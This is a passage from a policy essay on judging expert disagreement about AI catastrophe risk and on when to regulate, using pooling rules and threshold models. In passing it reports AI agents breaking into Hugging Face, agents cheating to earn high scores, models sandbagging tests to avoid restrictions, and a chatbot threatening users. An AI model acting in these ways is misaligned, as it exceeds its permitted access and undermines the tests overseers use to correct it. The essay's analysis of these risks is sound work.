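| The result will be a catastrophe | Disease, infrastructure, warfare, disaster response | Whether a law would prevent it |
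| Governments should act now | Law, economics, the record of regulators | How large the danger is |

Most of the prominent people who warn about AI are experts in building models or studying their failures. The sceptical superforecasters relied more on general knowledge about how hard it is to kill everyone and how societies respond to danger. Hinton's work on neural networks is a good reason to listen to him about what they can learn, but it gives us little reason to trust his predictions about how Congress would react to an accident.

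David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, is a leading critic of the proposed rules. He would rank near the bottom of Anderson's scale on whether engineers can control AI, but he may know better than Hinton what a licensing system would cost a start-up. A non-expert can therefore trust different people on different claims.

### Can a novice judge the arguments?

Goldman separates statements that only experts can assess from those anyone can assess. Anyone can confirm that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI has reported it. Few people can judge whether the returns to AI research are high enough to cause an intelligence explosion, and even specialists are unsure.

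A novice who can't follow the technical points can still watch how the experts argue. If one keeps answering objections and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may only show practice at debating. Anderson gives the example of someone who denies evolution and claims that there are no transitional fossils. When a palaeontologist lists a series of ancestors of the whale, the denier repeats the claim, and a listener who knows no biology can see that he hasn't answered.

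The most careful people on both sides of the AI dispute pass this test. In the 2023 study that brought worried and sceptical forecasters together for eight weeks, each side could summarise the other's case well. Christiano admits where his evidence is weak. LeCun gives reasons for thinking that language models will not reach human-level intelligence. But calling p(doom) a wild guess doesn't answer Christiano's argument about how training shapes an agent's behaviour.

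Cruder versions of both positions are harder to defend. Anyone who says that people can always switch AI off has to explain why OpenAI was so slow to stop the run its monitors flagged in September. None of this year's incidents shows how AI would reach everybody, which people who predict that it will kill everybody within a few years need to explain.

Anderson also expects responsible experts to share their data and to let their peers examine a finding before they take it to the press. Many of this autumn's warnings fall short, because they appeared in personal essays, podcasts and posts, and some relied on private company data. Even if a company has good reasons for secrecy, readers should give less weight to a claim they can't check. The AI Futures Project does better, since it publishes its methods and grades its own mistakes.

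### Prizes and past predictions

Prizes are little help here because Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a Turing Award, which puts all three at the top of Anderson's scale. Goldman treats a credential as a sign that established experts agree with the holder about the basics of a field. The three men won for their work on deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, and the judges did not assess anyone's views on whether machines would take over.

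Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a prediction that only experts can make is often easy for anyone to check later. His example is a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether it would happen, but on the day anyone in the city will be able to see whether it does.

Forecasts of AI's test scores can now be checked, and specialists predicted them better than superforecasters did. Both sides have also been right about some broader questions. Safety researchers correctly predicted that agents trained to earn high scores would find ways to cheat. None of the AAAI Fellows who answered Etzioni's 2016 poll expected superintelligence within ten years, and they were right too. These successes are little evidence of whether people will lose control of much more capable systems. If people do lose control, it may be too late to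 act by the time anyone knows who was right.

### Why might insiders be more worried than outsiders?

*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) describes a pattern in which the people most confident in a technology are those who rely on it or promote it without building it. The people who produce knowledge about the technology are fairly uncertain, because they know how much can go wrong. People further away, or committed to a rival technology, are also doubtful. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology, the confident people in the middle form a trough. MacKenzie, a sociologist who had studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles for his book *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), calls it an oversimplification to assume, as people often do, that those who know a technology best trust it most and that fear comes from ignorance.

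People who doubt a technology without working closely on it may have political reasons. Barry Goldwater, a long-time sceptic of missiles, made their accuracy an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign, according to *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a reading group's note on MacKenzie's work.

AI seems to fit the pattern in some ways. Safety researchers at the companies would be at the near end, AI researchers elsewhere in the middle and the public at the far end. Pew found that the experts it surveyed were far more optimistic than the public. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) summarises reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. These employees have used models that outsiders haven't seen, which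 is a good reason to take their alarm about those models seriously.

But missile engineers doubted that their product would perform as well as its promoters claimed. The alarmed AI researchers doubt that they can control their product, but are more confident than most outsiders that it will soon be extraordinarily capable. MacKenzie's pattern gives some reason to trust their doubts about control but none to trust their short timelines, since under that pattern builders should be the most aware of a technology's limits.

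Insiders' doubts can also sound worse than they are. The climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe told The Christian Science Monitor for *Behind the climate hype* that "the more you know about models, the less you trust them", yet she still relies on climate models to plan for the future. Builders aren't always the best judges either, since people can grow attached to what they have made. And the pattern can't explain why LeCun, who has built AI systems for decades, is calm, while Amodei, a chief executive with a product to promote, is alarmed. A fairer test would compare employees of the same company who have and haven't used its newest models, adjusting for how worried they were when they joined.

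### Who gains from a warning?

Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. When non-profit organisations paid for the research, 38% of the reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% when drug companies paid. Money can bias researchers even when they don't lie, usually in favour of the sponsor's product.

AI companies' warnings are harder to interpret because they make the product sound both impressive and unsafe. Telling investors that a model may soon outthink humanity makes it sound valuable, but admitting that nobody knows how to control it does not, unless the speaker adds that only their own company can be trusted with it.

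Sacks thinks the warnings serve regulatory capture, in which rules come to benefit the firms they are meant to restrain. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. By March 2026 he allowed that Anthropic's motives might be ideological, but he still called its proposals "a form of regulatory capture" because they would protect big companies from new competitors, according to a transcript from MRC Free Speech America (2026), an advocacy group. He repeated the charge after Amodei published his proposals for legislation on 30 November, saying that small developers could not absorb the fixed costs as large laboratories could.

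The later version of his argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on knowing what anyone privately thinks. If complying with a law cost every AI company $20 million a year, that would be about 0.03% of the $65 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic was on track for in August, but all the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million.

Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a set level, as Kahn (2026) explains in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* An exemption for companies earning less than $500 million would cover the start-up in the example. A challenger earning $600 million would still pay 3.3% of its revenue, about 100 times Anthropic's share, so fully answering Sacks would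 require duties that rise gradually with company size.

Kahn sides mostly with Amodei. He points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety and labour rules, although large chains probably find it easier to comply. His example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is less reassuring about AI, where only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model even without regulation.

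If Sacks is right, legislators should write a different rule, but they would need a separate reason to think the danger is small.

### Did fear sell the shares?

Anthropic's stock-market listing made many people more suspicious of warnings like Hubinger's, which some saw as "fear marketing", as Axios called it. The listing, on 19 November, raised $81.3 billion, and the shares closed their first day 17% higher (Direct Message News, 2026, *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”*). Amodei was reportedly set to sell about $250 million in shares (Blakeley, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO and the Danger to All of Us*).

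So he and his colleagues had a large financial interest in how investors saw the company. It is less clear that talk of extinction served that interest. The prospectus devoted more than 90 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". One analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing lifts markets but raises AI safety fears* thought that investors might reassess the risks and demand a higher return from AI companies in the near term, which would lower share prices. Another thought that such candour would help in the long run. Securities law also requires companies to tell investors what could go wrong, and a company that leaves out a risk may be sued. The prospectus is therefore weak evidence of either marketing or sincere fear.

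The marketing explanation also doesn't explain why many people with no Anthropic shares to sell warn about AI. Before the listing, more than 80 researchers, executives and academics signed a statement calling the company reckless. They included Judea Pearl, another Turing Award winner, and Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. According to UA.News' *More than 80 experts warn investors ahead of Anthropic’s IPO*, they were worried about AI that creates new versions of itself, and critics among them accused Anthropic of lobbying for rules that suited it. Like Sacks, they are suspicious of the company, but they don't share his calm about the technology. Tegmark's institute campaigns on AI risk, so he isn't disinterested either, but he gains nothing from a high Anthropic share price.

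### What the doubters stand to gain or lose

Sacks has worked as a venture capitalist, and people who invest in start-ups usually profit when those start-ups face fewer rules. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is pursuing an alternative to large language models, so it benefits if investors decide those models are a dead end. He held that view long before he founded the company, so money is unlikely to explain it. Academic researchers also have stakes, because attention and grants that go to extinction risk may leave less for work on bias or on rival approaches to AI.

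Marcus has built much of his public reputation on doubting the industry's claims. In *Just say no to Anthropic’s IPO* (Marcus, 2026), he said that he wouldn't buy the shares, pointing out that the company had rarely made a profit and had nearly $900 billion in future liabilities. He may be right about its finances, but a company can lose money and still build a dangerous system.

Interests also influence the defence of Anthropic. When Sacks attacked the company in 2025, the investor Reid Hoffman called it "one of the good guys". He acknowledged that his firm had invested in Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025).

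Some people who issue warnings have also made sacrifices. Hinton left Google before he spoke out, and Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, which is expensive for a company racing its competitors. Such sacrifices are good evidence that people mean what they say, but much weaker evidence that they are right, because people also give up jobs and money for mistaken beliefs.

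Experts on every side have interests at stake, so their most informative statements are often the ones that go against those interests. For example, Marcus conceded that AI could amplify serious risks, Hubinger admitted that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence, and Christiano expressed doubts about the feedback loop.

### Why a thousand signatures are not a thousand opinions

More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed the July letter on pacing AI development. Goldman explains why a novice may learn less from such a number than it seems. Each extra person adds evidence only when they would probably have noticed if the claim were false. A thousand followers who believe whatever their guru says add nothing to his opinion, and a rumour doesn't become more credible when a fourth person repeats it.

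He shows this with Bayes' rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose Emma thinks there is a 10% chance that some warning is correct, which is odds of 1 to 9. She then learns that an expert endorses it, and she thinks the expert would be twice as likely to do so if it were true. Her odds rise to 2 to 9, or about 18%. The effect of nine more endorsements depends on how the other experts formed their opinions:

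| How the other nine experts decided | Factor for each | Emma's final probability |
|---|---|---|
| They judged independently | 2 | 99% |
| They mostly followed the first, with a little checking | 1.1 | 34% |
| They would have agreed whether or not the claim was true | 1 | 18% |

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions isn't true in general and that his formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. An important exception is when people choose their guru carefully and drop gurus who make mistakes, because a large following is then some evidence that the guru is reliable. That evidence helps an outsider only if the followers could spot mistakes, and mistakes are hard to spot when the subject is an event that has never happened.

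The people who signed the letter were only partly independent of one another. Many of them worked together at Anthropic, where they could read the same internal reports and talk to the same colleagues. Yet many gave their own reasons, often based on what they had seen models do. Goldman counts people as partly independent if they examine another person's reasons and try to refute them. Agreement among employees of rival companies should also carry more weight than the same number of names from one company, though they may all have been reading the same few essays. The doubters aren't fully independent of one another either, since many of them repeat LeCun's argument about language models.

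Self-selection makes agreement look stronger still. Imagine that 1,000 researchers study the case for worrying about loss of control, and 200 find it convincing. Half of those 200 go into safety work, compared with 2% of the other 800:

convinced share of safety researchers = 100 ÷ (100 + 16) ≈ 86%

Only 20% of those who studied the argument accepted it, but 86% of those who went on to specialize do. Nobody has lied or reasoned badly. A journalist who surveyed only the specialists would report that a large majority of the people who know most about the subject accept the argument.

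Something similar happens when companies hire. *Wall Street Is Wrong About Anthropic*, a commentary in The Algorithmic Bridge, says that hardly anyone at Anthropic's headquarters thinks of AI as a normal technology. People who see it that way have less reason to apply there. Universities and companies like LeCun's, by contrast, are more attractive to researchers who doubt that today's approach will lead to human-level AI.

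Self-selection doesn't make specialists ignorant, but it does mean that the share of them who are worried mostly reflects who entered the field. Changes of mind are more informative, particularly when people move away from the view that drew them to their work. Hinton spent decades building neural networks before he became alarmed about them, so self-selection into safety work can't explain his alarm. A safety researcher who became less worried after years of study would deserve the same attention.

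### How to combine two numbers

A legislator who has applied all these tests may still trust two groups about equally. At the end of the eight-week study, the median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among the worried participants and 0.12% among the sceptics. Combining such estimates by a stated rule is called pooling, and the result depends heavily on the rule.

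The simplest rule is the arithmetic mean:

(20% + 0.12%) ÷ 2 ≈ 10%

Another rule is to convert each probability to odds, take the geometric mean by multiplying the odds together and finding the square root, and then convert the result back to a probability:

20% → 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25

0.12% → 0.0012 ÷ 0.9988 ≈ 0.0012

√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173, which is a probability of about 1.7%

Both calculations use the same two opinions and give them equal weight, yet one answer is about six times the other. The rules also react differently when one side becomes more extreme:

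| Worried group | Sceptics | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 0.12% | 45% | 9.4% |
| 20% | 0.0001% | 10% | 0.05% |

When the sceptics become far more confident that there is no danger, the arithmetic mean hardly changes but the geometric mean falls sharply. A single forecast of 0% would make the geometric mean zero, however worried everyone else was.

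The arithmetic mean is defensible when a listener thinks that one group basically understands the situation, the other doesn't, and there is no way to tell which is which. It then works like any other calculation about an unknown state of the world. If w is the chance that the worried group is the one to trust:

risk = w × 20% + (1 − w) × 0.12%

If the listener gives each group an even chance of being right, the estimate is 10%. To reach 1.7% this way, the listener would have to give the worried group only about an 8% chance of being right. This approach may describe the AI dispute better, because the two groups disagree about how the world works and didn't converge after weeks of argument.

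The geometric mean of odds makes more sense when both groups are estimating the same thing and each is off by some multiple, perhaps one too high and the other too low. It also gives the same result whether the listener pools the estimates before or after updating on new evidence that multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. If that factor is ten, the result is about 15% either way. The arithmetic mean gives 53% if the listener pools first and 36% if the listener updates first, unless the listener also shifts trust towards the group that had considered the evidence more likely.

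Neither rule corrects for dependence among experts or for self-selection. Goldman criticises a well-known model of weighted averaging because it gives each of a guru's followers a separate weight. If one sceptic estimated 0.12% and 100 people all copied the same 20% estimate, the arithmetic mean would be almost 20%. In the eight-week study, a listener can avoid the most obvious version of this problem by treating each side as one opinion. But the organisers recruited people because they disagreed, so the equal size of the groups is no reason to give them equal weight.

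For some decisions, the choice of pooling rule makes no difference. A measure worth adopting whenever the risk exceeds 1% would pass with either pooled figure, though not with the sceptics' own. If the threshold were 5%, it would pass with the arithmetic mean but not with the geometric mean. An official should therefore choose the pooling rule, and explain why, before finding out which policy it supports.

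## When does it pay to regulate before the evidence is settled?

Officials who have estimated the probability of catastrophe still have to decide when to act. If they regulate now, they may write a bad rule because they know too little. If they wait, they may understand the danger better but be less able to prevent it.

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in Britain, argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that a government can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but can't yet foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, businesses and households depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This became known as the Collingridge dilemma.

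Collingridge recommended that governments use trial and error rather than ban whatever they can't predict. He wanted technology introduced in small steps, with limited damage from mistakes and no designs that rule out trial and error. A lot of AI suits this approach. If a chatbot gives bad advice, the company can withdraw it and release a corrected one. But trial and error is useless if the first serious error is permanent, and nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

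### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), calls a similar problem the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act early on weak evidence may entrench ineffective or harmful measures. If they wait for strong evidence, they may act too late to protect anyone. Collingridge thought early action was easy but poorly informed, and the Report adds that early mistakes can be hard to undo.

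AI makes the dilemma worse. The best systems improve from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Companies keep much of what they know about their training data and internal tests to themselves. Outsiders can't afford to repeat the work, since the cost of training the most advanced models has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020.

The Report also gives an example of how an early rule can become outdated. Some governments regulate models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that a model performs better when it uses more computing power to work on an answer. They can therefore make a model more capable without crossing the legal threshold.

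The Report makes no policy recommendations. In February, Bengio and colleagues found it difficult to say at what point a model would be likely enough to undermine control that governments should require safeguards. It is still difficult, and this makes waiting harder to defend, because a government that waits for evidence has to know what evidence would be enough to act on.

### Keeping a choice open

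In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible step has an easily overlooked disadvantage when people expect to learn more later, because they lose the chance to use what they learn. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value."

Suppose a government can dam a valley, which would bring benefits worth 60. If it leaves the valley wild, the valley will prove to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal chances, and the government will find out which in ten years. The wild valley is worth 50 on average, so the dam looks better. But the government could also wait. Half the time it would learn that the valley is worth 100 and keep it. Otherwise it would build the dam ten years late, for a benefit of perhaps 50:

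0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75

Waiting is better than building now by 15, but only because the government can use the new information. If it expected to learn nothing in those ten years, it should build the dam at once.

People who fear loss of control see building superintelligence as the irreversible choice. Nobody could undo extinction or a permanent takeover, whereas a company can resume a paused project. Opponents of regulation can also appeal to irreversibility. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in 1987 that governments gain powers in a crisis and seldom give all of them back afterwards. An AI regulator might be similarly hard to remove, because it would defend its staff and budget, and some large companies might come to favor its rules. Delay can also do permanent harm. If AI would have led to a cure for a disease, postponing the cure by five years would mean that patients died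 whom it could have saved.

So whether to regulate early depends not just on whether a loss is permanent, but on how large and how likely it is, and on whether we would learn anything by waiting. Extinction would be a much larger loss than a bad law, which a later legislature can repeal. But a law that expires after three years unless legislators renew it leaves more choices open than a permanent one, so option value also matters when deciding how to write a law.

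### The precautionary principle

Some people think that uncertainty about a grave danger is itself a reason to hold back. The strong form of this precautionary principle forbids a new technology until its developers prove it harmless. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, contains a weaker form, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage could be serious or irreversible.

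Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including precautions. Suppose a new AI system might escape human control but might also help find treatments for cancer. Releasing it could cause a catastrophe, and blocking it could mean more patients die. Nobody can prove that either choice is harmless, so the principle rules out both. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they focus on the vivid danger and ignore the dangers of avoiding it.

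Sunstein's objection refutes the strong form of the precautionary principle but not the weak form, which allows governments to act without full proof of harm and doesn't require proof of safety. But the weak form gives little guidance on how much evidence is enough or how to tell whether a measure is worth its cost. Sunstein accepts extra precautions against catastrophes, particularly irreversible ones, as long as governments account for the costs of those precautions and the new risks they create.

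### A threshold for acting now

A simple model shows how to do that counting. Suppose advanced AI is dangerous with probability p, and if it is, it will cause a loss L unless someone intervenes. The government can adopt a rule now, at a cost c that includes any benefits the rule delays. If AI is dangerous, acting now prevents a share e1 of the loss.

The government can also wait. If the danger is real, a clear warning arrives in time with chance q. The government then pays c for the rule and averts a share e2 of the loss. If no warning arrives in time, it suffers the whole loss. If AI turns out to be safe, waiting costs nothing, because the model leaves out false alarms. The expected costs are:

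acting now = c + p × (1 − e1) × L

waiting = p × [q × (c + (1 − e2) × L) + (1 − q) × L]

Both expressions contain p × L, which cancels out. Acting now is then cheaper when:

c < p × [L × (e1 − q × e2) + q × c]

Dividing by the expression in square brackets, as long as it is positive, gives the probability of danger above which it pays to act now:

p > c ÷ [L × (e1 − q × e2) + q × c]

If there is no chance of a timely warning, q is zero and the threshold becomes c ÷ (e1 × L). This is the break-even rule from the earlier example of a minister weighing a $10 billion measure, which assumed that the minister could not act later. If a warning is certain to arrive in time and late action works as well as early action, the threshold is 100%, so the government should always wait.

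Suppose the loss is 100, the rule costs 1 and acting now averts half the loss. The last two columns of the table show the expected costs when the danger has a 5% chance of being real:

| Prospects for a warning | Chance it comes in time (q) | Share of loss averted afterwards (e2) | Threshold | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 50% | 40% | 3.3% | 3.5 | 4.0 |
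| Good | 90% | 50% | 17% | 3.5 | 2.8 |

A 5% risk therefore justifies acting now if a timely warning is unlikely, and waiting if one is likely. Two ministers could agree on how likely the danger is, how bad it would be and what the rule would cost, and still disagree about timing because only one of them expects a warning. Public arguments about AI mostly concern the probability of danger, but the chance of a timely warning can matter as much.

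The two pooled estimates from the eight-week study of worried and sceptical forecasters are 10% and 1.7%. If the prospects for a warning were poor, the threshold would be 3.3%, which lies between the two estimates, so the choice of pooling rule would determine whether early regulation pays. If the prospects were good, the threshold would be 17%, which is above both estimates, so the choice would make no difference.

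Everything in the table depends on assumed numbers, and some of them matter a great deal:

- *Size of the loss*: if the loss were 10,000 times the cost of the rule, as it might be for extinction, the thresholds would fall to about 0.03% and 0.2%. Even the median sceptic in that study, at 0.12%, would then act now if the prospects for a warning were poor, and wait if they were good.
- *Cost of the rule*: if the rule cost 5 instead of 1, perhaps because legislators could never repeal it, the threshold with poor prospects would rise from 3.3% to 15%.
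- *Quality of the early rule*: if a hasty rule averted only a tenth of the loss, waiting would be better at any probability of danger, even with poor prospects for a warning. Waiting would avert 20% of the loss on average (half of 40%), and the government would pay for the rule only if it proved necessary.

The last case is the strongest reason to wait, because it applies even if one thinks the danger is large. But the model assumes that the government can act only once. If the government could adopt a crude rule now and improve it later, it would lose less by starting early.

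False alarms would make waiting less attractive. Suppose a warning has a one-in-five chance of appearing even when AI is safe, and the government acts on it. Waiting would then sometimes lead the government to regulate needlessly, and the thresholds would fall to about 2.6% and 14%. After frequent false alarms, officials might also ignore a real one, which would be another reason not to rely on warnings.

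### Would a warning come in time?

Nobody has measured the chance of a timely warning about AI, but it depends on three steps. Evidence of the danger has to appear before the disaster, it has to reach people with the power to act, and they have to act soon enough. Someone could be fairly optimistic about each step, putting the chances at 90%, 80% and 70%, and the chance of all three would still be only about 50%.

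Regulators have good reason to expect some evidence before a large accident. The AI agents that misbehaved in 2026 did so clumsily and left long records, and many forecasters expect smaller accidents to come first. But an AI system capable of a lasting escape might hide its intentions better, and the first system caught might not be the most dangerous one.

The second step looks weaker. OpenAI didn't know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, and METR's researchers could not publish some of what they had seen at Anthropic. The third step depends on how fast AI improves. If Chan and colleagues' central calculation is right, AI progress could become ten times as fast within about 17 months of full automation. A legislature that waited for full automation before starting work on a law would probably still be negotiating it by then.

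The warning may also have come already. Anyone who thinks it was the attack on Hugging Face should no longer be asking whether to wait. The model oversimplifies this, since everyone in it recognises a warning when they see one. Experts still disagree about what the incidents mean, as Yudkowsky predicted.

### The case for slow adoption

A government can also let a technology spread gradually and learn along the way. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, worked out how fast this should happen. They model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt it only when:

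output gained now > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × total loss if stuck

The yearly chance of disaster falls over time because each year without one makes it more likely that the technology is safe. In their main example, the technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and if it is, a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster would lower the chance that the technology is dangerous to about 8%, and 40 years would lower it to about 3%.

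They also assume that half the sectors using the new technology could not switch back and that a disaster would do damage worth one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, the best plan takes about 40 years to bring it into every sector. Under their formula, the whole economy stays on the old technology for roughly the first 18 years.

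If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take longer still, almost 60 years. Although a faster-improving technology offers more, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that its capacity for harm grows with its abilities. Faster improvement also makes a short delay matter less, because most of the benefits lie further in the future. Faster improvement justifies slower adoption only when a disaster would do more damage than the technology is worth; otherwise, it justifies faster adoption.

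In this model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on each sector equal to the expected damage its companies ignore would correct this. A government that couldn't design such taxes could instead keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors for a fixed time and let the others use it.

The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts for AI. The 20% is double the median of about 10% in one of AI Impacts' surveys, to allow for disasters short of extinction, so the survey's problems affect it too. The dates also depend heavily on how soon a disaster would strike. If it took five years on average instead of 20, people would learn much faster from its absence, and in the slower-growth case the same formula would give full adoption after about 21 years.

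Two other assumptions in the model matter more for loss of control. The first is that people learn whether the technology is dangerous as time passes, however few sectors use it. If they can learn only by using it, they learn less by holding back, and small trials become more valuable. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this and leave it for later work. The second is that regulation applies when companies adopt a technology, but the feared systems might escape during development.

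### Should the evidence come first?

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 colleagues called for AI policy based on science. They wrote that if governments adopt "highly committal policy", the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". Their reasoning resembles the model's treatment of costly rules, in that a government should be more certain when a mistake would do more harm.

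Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding evidence first can prevent it from appearing. Companies hold much of the evidence and have little reason to share it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others, and there is no record of an unprecedented disaster until it happens. A government that acts only on existing evidence will therefore systematically neglect some risks, however large they are.

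They also point to motives. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies asked for more research to delay regulation, and five of the 17 people who signed the 2024 article had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose. That is a good reason to read the article carefully, but it doesn't show that the article is wrong. Researchers who are worried about AI can also be biased, in the opposite direction, because they choose to run experiments that might reveal alarming behaviour.

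Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the label is process regulation. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they see it as a reason not to postpone process regulation, which is often meant to improve that understanding.

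Process regulation, in their sense, can be either substantial or light. A law that let an inspector halt a training run because the company had skipped a required safety assessment would be substantial process regulation, since someone outside the company could stop the project.

Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would produce evidence whatever the main danger turns out to be. Developers would register their frontier models with the government, commission outside risk assessments, report serious incidents and record how they would shut a system down. The law would also protect whistleblowers. It matters that these records are compulsory, because lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products in case the documents turn up in court.

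Casper and colleagues call the harm from unnecessary paperwork practically negligible compared with the risks of AI. That is reasonable for registration, but an outside risk assessment is more than paperwork, and the cost of 15 duties adds up. The burden would be greatest for small companies, as Sacks argues about fixed costs in general. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily, but that doesn't show that smaller companies could afford it.

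The threshold model gives a rough idea of what such evidence is worth. In the case with a 5% risk and poor prospects for a warning, acting now costs 3.5 and waiting costs 4.0. If reporting duties raised the chance of a timely warning from 50% to 90%, and late action still averted 40% of the loss, the expected cost of waiting would fall to about 3.2, making it the better choice. The government should be willing to pay up to about 0.25 for the reporting duties, a quarter of what the main rule costs.

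Gathering evidence only helps if someone acts on it, and a regulator can't respond to an alarming test result if it has no power to do so. So the case for gathering evidence is partly a case for giving a regulator some powers in advance, even if it doesn't use them yet.

By 2025 Bommasani and a slightly larger group, including Arvind Narayanan, had moved closer to this position. They argued that policy should speed up the production of evidence as well as respond to it, and warned that industries had misused calls for evidence before. They listed loss of control among the risks with only partial evidence, where experts' predictions differ widely. They thought such disagreement should prompt governments to find out more. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require major companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor the effects of AI in use, and protect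 independent researchers from being sued or banned for testing models in good faith.

They also recommended work on "if-then" rules, which state in advance what a government will do if particular evidence appears. People who disagree about when an AI system will be able to copy itself and evade shutdown might still agree on what should happen if one does. Such a rule makes a timely response more likely because legislators have already debated what to do. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay made a similar suggestion, that a society could choose its own fire alarm.

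The hard part of writing an if-then rule is choosing a trigger that won't go off needlessly or too late. A company that expects a bad test result to trigger restrictions also has a reason not to look for one. The International AI Safety Report notes that, in experiments, some models scored lower than usual when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. Such a rule therefore works best when someone other than the developer runs the tests, and when a missing or unreliable result also has consequences.

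### If AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think probabilities of extinction are too unreliable for policy, also give a reason for patience. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI's benefits and risks come mostly from its use, not its development, and that its use in important work spreads slowly. They examined about 50 ways organisations use predictions about individuals to make decisions, such as assessing criminals' risk of reoffending. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, largely because newer ones are harder to test for safety. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

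If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, there will be time to notice and correct problems. People would keep control by ordinary means, such as auditing AI systems before use and monitoring them afterwards. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk because the true risk might be zero, and further research could show whether it is. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, which means taking steps now that make later surprises easier to handle. Better defences against cyberattacks, for example, would help whether the attacker was a criminal or an AI system.

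They reject nonproliferation, the policy of limiting who can have powerful AI, because they think it would leave the world dependent on a few companies, so that one failure could affect everyone. They also expect good warnings and effective late action, and they think restrictions have greater downsides than their supporters admit. In the threshold model, all three views favour waiting.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, replies that the least cautious users determine how fast AI spreads. While hospitals hesitated over official prediction tools, doctors began using ChatGPT on their own. One study found that 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions, and another found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures show that many people use AI but not how much they rely on it, since a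 doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan still makes the decision.

Their better point is that slow adoption elsewhere may not matter, because the most important users are the AI companies. These companies face little regulation and can use each new model for research immediately. If AI research then accelerates sharply, the time between a warning and a disaster could shrink to months, even while most hospitals still use old software. The attack on Hugging Face supports this point because it arose during development. It also gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support, because OpenAI contained the agents by ordinary means.

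The AI Futures Project also rejects a separate category of speculative risks. Narayanan and Kapoor give nuclear war as an example of a non-speculative risk, but forecasters disagree about that too. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were at or below 16% and a quarter were at or above 40%. This disagreement weakens the distinction but doesn't remove it, because those quartiles differ by a factor of 2.5, while the quartiles for AI experts' estimates of extinction in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of 48. Nuclear weapons also exist and have killed people, so nobody doubts that the risk is above zero.

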